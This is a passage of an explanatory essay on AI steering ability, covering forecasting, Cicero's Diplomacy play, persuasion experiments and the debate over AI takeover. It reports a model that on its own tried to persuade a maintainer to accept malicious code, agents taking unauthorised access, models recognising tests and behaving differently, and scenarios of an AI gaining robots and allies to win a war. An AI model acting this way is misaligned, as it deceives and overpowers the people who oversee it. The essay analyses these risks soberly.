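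De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the systems' main advantage is speed. A language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, his company's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

Accurate forecasts can still lead to bad decisions, because steering requires predicting what would happen after each possible action, including actions that nobody has tried. Suppose a shop sells 100 umbrellas in a rainy week at full price and would sell 120 at a discount. In a dry week, it would sell 40 at full price and 50 at a discount. The owner offers discounts only in dry weeks, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can learn to predict 100 sales at full price and 50 at a discount, and will always be right. But if the forecaster advises the owner to stop discounting in order to sell more, dry-week sales will fall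 from 50 to 40.

De Neufville argues that people who use forecasts can't learn from a single probability why something is likely or what would make it less so. They need to compare many alternatives, which is too slow and expensive with human forecasters but may be practical with AI. They also need the power to act on the best one.

Financial markets are an exception, because a forecast there is nearly a plan. If a contract costs 40 cents and has a 60 percent chance of paying $1, buying it gains 20 cents on average. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a forecasting company who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is nearly 16 doublings, or about one every two weeks. Founders are more likely to talk about such gains than about losses, but the example shows how skill at prediction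 could become money. In the contests, the organisers choose the questions and the systems choose only how to research them. A trading system also has to choose its bets, though a person still decided that it should trade.

### From board moves to negotiation

Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, was an early system that got results by talking to people. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control European powers, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players usually need allies to make progress, but they are not required to keep their promises.

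Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe Cicero in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning*. It worked in four steps:

1. Predict what each player will do, from the board and the conversations so far.
2. Search for good moves given those predictions, and for moves by the other player that would suit both of them.
3. Give these intended moves to a language model, which writes messages that fit them.
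4. Discard messages that make no sense or would damage the plan.

In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. People set its goal and designed the four steps, but it chose its own moves and allies.

Winning a negotiation game doesn't require being the best negotiator, though. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studied two dozen further games with people and found that Cicero was worse than people at persuasion and deception. It won mainly through strategy, which was handled by the part of the system most like AlphaGo Zero.

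### Out-arguing experts

Newer language models are very persuasive in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI system, and rate it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

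| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even then, none of them was clearly more persuasive than the AI systems.

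The AI systems wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. So the AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from the volume of claims they make, including some false ones.

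The AI also increased donations more than human canvassers did in another experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on it.

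The researchers chose both the goal and the strategy in these experiments. They told the AI to influence opinions by providing information and to seek donations by explaining what a gift would achieve. The AI chose the facts and the words. The results show great skill at carrying out a plan for persuasion, but they don't show whether an AI system would choose a good target, find the right person to approach or know when to stop.

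### Getting people to listen

The participants in those studies had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people are using a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

| Group | Change in opinion |
| --- | --- |
| Eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up | 1 percentage point |
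| An ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 21 percentage points |
| An ordinary chatbot only | (comparison group) |

The covert chatbot may have had little effect because the topic seldom came up, because hiding its purpose made its arguments weaker, or both. A one-point change across a whole electorate could still decide a very close vote, but only if nearly everyone used the same manipulated chatbot and there was no equally effective argument on the other side. This experiment is a better guide to the effects of covert persuasion than the 14-minute debates are.

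Reaching people openly is difficult too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and finds almost none. One campaign used AI to text with voters, and only 1.7 percent replied. At that rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies. Even if every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open ones in the experiment, only about 360 people would change their minds, and many would probably change back.

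Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and an AI-generated advertisement isn't a conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments on 19,145 people that language models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements.

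The need to get people's attention also limits how much money AI can save on persuasion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The conversation has become very cheap, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes to reaching someone who will take part.

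An election is a demanding test, however, because a campaign has to persuade many people by a fixed date. An agent that needs a password, a signature or a delivery may have to persuade only one. If one person in 100 would agree and each decides independently, asking 300 people gives a 95 percent chance that at least one will agree (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Repeated attempts help coding agents in the same way, but they are less reliable with people because someone who refuses may warn the others.

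In at least one case, people gave an AI system a goal and it chose on its own to pursue that goal through persuasion. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge in the summer of 2026. Without permission, it tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Unlike the participants in the debates, the maintainer had not agreed to take part.

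## Could such steering let an AI system overpower people?

The claim that an AI system could overpower people takes the reasoning from Go, code and mathematics to its furthest point. It has four premises:

1. AI systems already steer well in several domains. Few people in this debate deny it.
2. The skill will reach the world at large. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt this for long-range plans. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect it to happen slowly and under human control.
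3. Some systems will have aims that people do not share. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on a computer science blog, questions whether AI has aims at all. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether the aims would be dangerous.
4. Such a system would win a conflict with people. Barak and Edelman, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Grace all attack this premise.

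Disagreements about the premises compound because the conclusion's probability comes from multiplying theirs. If the first premise is certain, someone who gives each of the other three an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, will put the conclusion at about 51 percent (0.8³). Someone who gives each 40 percent will put it at about 6 percent.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, gives some of the highest estimates of this risk, though they are his personal judgements. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes him as saying that building AI as fast as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". He also sees maybe a 20 percent chance that within a year misaligned AI will leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally.

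In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Ball objects to the authority given to such numbers, but he thinks the framing behind them needs challenging more. He argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else, helped by a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines, and that journalists assume the people who build the technology know best.

But some of the people raising the alarm work outside the industry. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) reports that 42 mathematicians wrote to the society's president that the speed of AI development is very worrying and that this isn't company hype. Terence Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with AI companies. The letter is a good answer to the charge of hype, but mathematicians' first-hand evidence is mostly about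 how fast AI has improved at mathematics, which bears on the first premise. Ball gives a good reason to discount testimony from inside the companies, but the other three premises could be true regardless of who profits from them.

### Would an AI system have aims that people do not share?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces such aims. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies review part 2* quotes their claim that demanding success on ever harder problems turns an AI into "the sort of thing that plots and plans". Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads. In its problem statement, quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), MIRI says that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have both the motive and the ability to destroy humanity, whether on purpose or as a by-product of doing something else.

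The post *Computers Don't Want* grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but objects to reasoning about AI as if it had preferences. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, used to argue much the same. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that his main argument in January 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now calls his arguments from that time "layer-1", meaning that they come to mind first and already have standard rejoinders. One rejoinder, from Dennett, is that saying "Stockfish wants checkmate" predicts what Stockfish will do, whether or not it feels anything.

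Gowers doesn't know how worried he ought to be, so he agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. He estimates that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the institute's starting premise that nobody has a rigorous understanding of what being safe would mean, "even in theory". Gowers's change of mind is some evidence that the quick dismissals fail, but not that Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

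In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) describes a similar shift among computer scientists. He writes that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved major mathematical problems. All of this has now happened. This makes the first premise very hard to deny and the third more plausible, but an agent that can escape a test environment may still be far from able to defeat people trying to stop it.

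The OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* reduces the case to two claims: that models spontaneously develop unintended goals during training and often do extreme things to achieve them, and that being able to overpower humanity would give them new ways to achieve those goals. The researcher isn't reassured by models' inefficient learning, because AI research mostly consists of improving a few chosen measures, and better models help find the next improvement.

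The two claims show that nobody should be confident about how an unconstrained model would behave. The researcher's further claim that such a model would probably destroy humanity needs more support. An option can be useful to an agent without being worth taking, as Gallow and Thorstad pointed out about power in general.

The statement's most original point is that good behaviour in a test is becoming weaker evidence of safety, because models increasingly detect when they are being watched. Suppose a model has an even chance of having safe aims, and a safe model passes a test 99 percent of the time. If an unsafe model passes only 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe to 83 percent. If an unsafe model recognises the test and also passes 99 percent of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 50 percent, so the test provides no evidence of safety.

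Grace doubts that useful systems must pursue their goals so single-mindedly. She imagines a series of increasingly goal-directed thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off, a more advanced one also controls the windows, and the most extreme builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Buyers would probably choose one much less extreme than the last, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Many goals, such as winning a timed chess game, are also too short-term to make a takeover worthwhile.

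Grace also described what the world might look like if she was right. In one version, demand would be mostly for systems that transform an input, such as GPT and DALL-E in 2022, rather than systems that try to bring something about. Companies now sell agents to millions of people, so that version looks wrong. The Hugging Face incident also shows that a short-term goal can lead to drastic steps. But Grace also makes Gallow's point about how much effort such steps take. That point still holds, because defeating humanity would take far more than the small effort the agents needed to break into a company's systems.

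### Does ability become power?

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term ones, such as running a company for a decade or taking over the world. People can judge a bridge design before anyone builds it, but they can't judge a ten-year strategy until it has played out.

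Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help less with long-term goals because the world is partly chaotic. Far enough into the future, even an excellent forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They find the same pattern in the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

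Long-term goals are also hard to train for. If each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6 percent of 100-step attempts will earn any reward (0.95¹⁰⁰). AlphaZero could still learn because chess and Go allow few moves at a time and a program can go back to an earlier position to try another move, which nobody can do in a war or a business.

Barak and Edelman conclude that the real contest would be between AI systems with long-term goals and people assisted by AI systems with short-term ones. They compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI, and see no reason for the all-AI firm to have a large advantage.

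There are good replies to several parts of this:

- An agent can pursue a distant goal without forecasting far ahead. Someone balancing a stick needs to predict only a fraction of a second at a time, and a system that wanted more resources could take whatever opportunity came up each week.
- A reader of the essay points out that an AI would need only one elaborate plan that worked. Showing that most such plans fail isn't enough.
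- The Swedish scores compare people with one another. They say little about a system that can run thousands of copies of itself.
- The assistants have to be trustworthy. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that defence against rogue agents will require "powerful, aligned AI". If the defending systems come from the same training as the attacker, they may have the same faults, as the manager and shopkeeper in Project Vend did.

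The results of forecasting contests so far fit Barak and Edelman's view fairly well. The best bots now match professional forecasters on events a few months away, whereas Go programs became far better than professional players. But the bots caught up only this year, so it's too early to say that they have reached their limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor question the step from ability to power more directly. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to separate "intelligence" into capability and power. For example, the best chess player in the world commands no army, while a mediocre president does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, because people have to turn new methods into products and then adopt them. The follow-up *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that a long causal chain connects what AI can do to its effects on society, and that people can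 apply controls at each link. Velikov's *AI as Normal Technology*, a summary of the original essay, lists some of these controls, including audits, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the permissions its task requires.

The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this view, since the agents took access that nobody had given them. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also objects that a technology can have gradual effects without being a tool people can easily control. The journalist Derek Thompson adds that earlier technologies did not improve themselves. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses."

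The two camps come closest on self-improvement, which they agree would be the most dangerous development, though they disagree mainly about how near it is. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, argues that once AI fully automates AI research, each improvement will increase the number and quality of the researchers working on the next. He thinks this could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. Narayanan, in a recent note, concedes that a closed loop of this kind could end human control, and suggests regulating it. He doesn't expect automating individual tasks to have the same effect, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

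Grace also argues that human power comes from knowledge and cooperation built up over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, so a system somewhat cleverer than one person shouldn't be able to match it alone.

However, AI systems needn't work alone, and Grace herself guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating. She therefore treats the total amount of AI labour as the important unknown. All AI systems together probably couldn't take over the world if they were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but they probably could if they matched a million human civilisations. It also matters how much of that labour goes to the systems' own aims instead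 of the work their owners assigned.

Grace finally tests the argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations can do things no individual can, and they pursue goals that don't quite match what people want, yet they haven't taken over. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or warn the public. That seems right, but then the argument depends on AI systems lacking such internal checks, as well as on their being capable and having different goals.

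### Disaster without a hostile AI

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all people. They sort them by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and illustrate each with a story:

| Who intends to kill | Story |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, machines' infrastructure replaces farmland, and people starve |
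| States | Automated defences answer each border violation with a larger attack, until the war is global |
| Institutions | A robotics company in conflict with governments releases a deadly pathogen |
| Individuals | A group rehearses an attack in simulated worlds, then carries it out |
| An AI system | A social media AI acquires robots, a more capable AI and human allies, and wins a war |

The categories cover every possible case, but the stories are only illustrations, and Critch and Tsimerman don't say how likely each story is. Some of the dates already look too early. In the first story, humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027, but projected shipments for 2026 are only 82,000.

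Only the last story depends on an AI system that intends to kill. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more concerned about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which is closer to the three middle stories. In the first story, people give up their jobs, then their votes and finally their land, and by the time they protest they have no power left, so there is hardly a conflict to win. The OpenAI researcher's best guess about an unconstrained AI is similar, that runaway industrialisation would make the planet uninhabitable for people.

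Even in the last story, people supply nearly everything the AI lacks. A robotics company provides robots at a discount as a publicity stunt. After a bribe and a slight threat, an employee of another company copies the more capable system. When the two systems announce that they are in charge, a large minority of humanity takes their side. The AI's main skill is getting people to help it. This makes the story easier to believe than one in which it builds an army by itself, but it also means people could stop it at many points.

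### Is a conflict with people like a game of Go?

Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that a smarter AI would win rests partly on games like chess and Go. In Go, both players have all the stones they need, take turns, see the whole board and follow the same rules. Almost the only thing left to decide the game is who plays better. A conflict between an AI system and people would differ in several ways:

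| Difference from Go | Mainly favours |
| --- | --- |
| People own the computers, money, factories and weapons at the start | People |
| People can change the rules, for example by cutting off power or access | People |
| The AI can't practise against the real world and start again | People |
| The AI may act in thousands of copies at once | The AI |
| The AI may think much faster | The AI, especially in contests fought through computers |
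| The AI may hide its aims until it is ready | The AI |
| People are divided, and some may help the other side | The AI |

In Go, a big enough head start in resources outweighs superhuman skill. The weaker player can start with free stones, and a professional who starts with nine would almost never lose to anyone, even though the best programs easily beat professionals in even games. People seem to have a head start much larger than nine stones over an AI system with no property, no legal rights and no control of its own power supply.

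But unlike free stones, resources can multiply. A system with a millionth of its opponents' resources would catch up after 20 doublings if they did nothing. They would probably respond, because the later doublings would be very hard to hide. An AI that already controlled a large share of the economy with its owners' approval would need far fewer doublings.

Thinking faster helps an AI system less when it has to wait for physical events. A system that thinks 100 times faster than people gets 100 days of thinking into one day, but a delivery that takes a week still takes a week. Franzen reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Speed and the ability to run many copies would help most in that kind of contest, which takes place online. An AI system that controlled the internet would not control the people who can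 unplug the network, but it could gain money, computing power and information about its opponents.

The number of attempts also matters, but its effect depends heavily on whether people notice failed attempts and respond to them. If an AI system could make 100 independent attempts at a takeover, each with a 1 percent chance of success, it would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If every failure alerted people and halved the next attempt's chance of success, the overall chance would be only about 2 percent.

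People can also practise against a copy of the AI, as the researchers who beat KataGo did. Their attack worked partly because KataGo played the same way whether or not anyone was looking for its weaknesses. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so practice could mislead people about how the model would behave in a real conflict.

Given how resources are divided now, people seem to have much larger advantages than the AI does. People's advantages would shrink if they gave AI systems control of companies, weapons and AI research before finding a reliable way to tell what those systems were aiming for.
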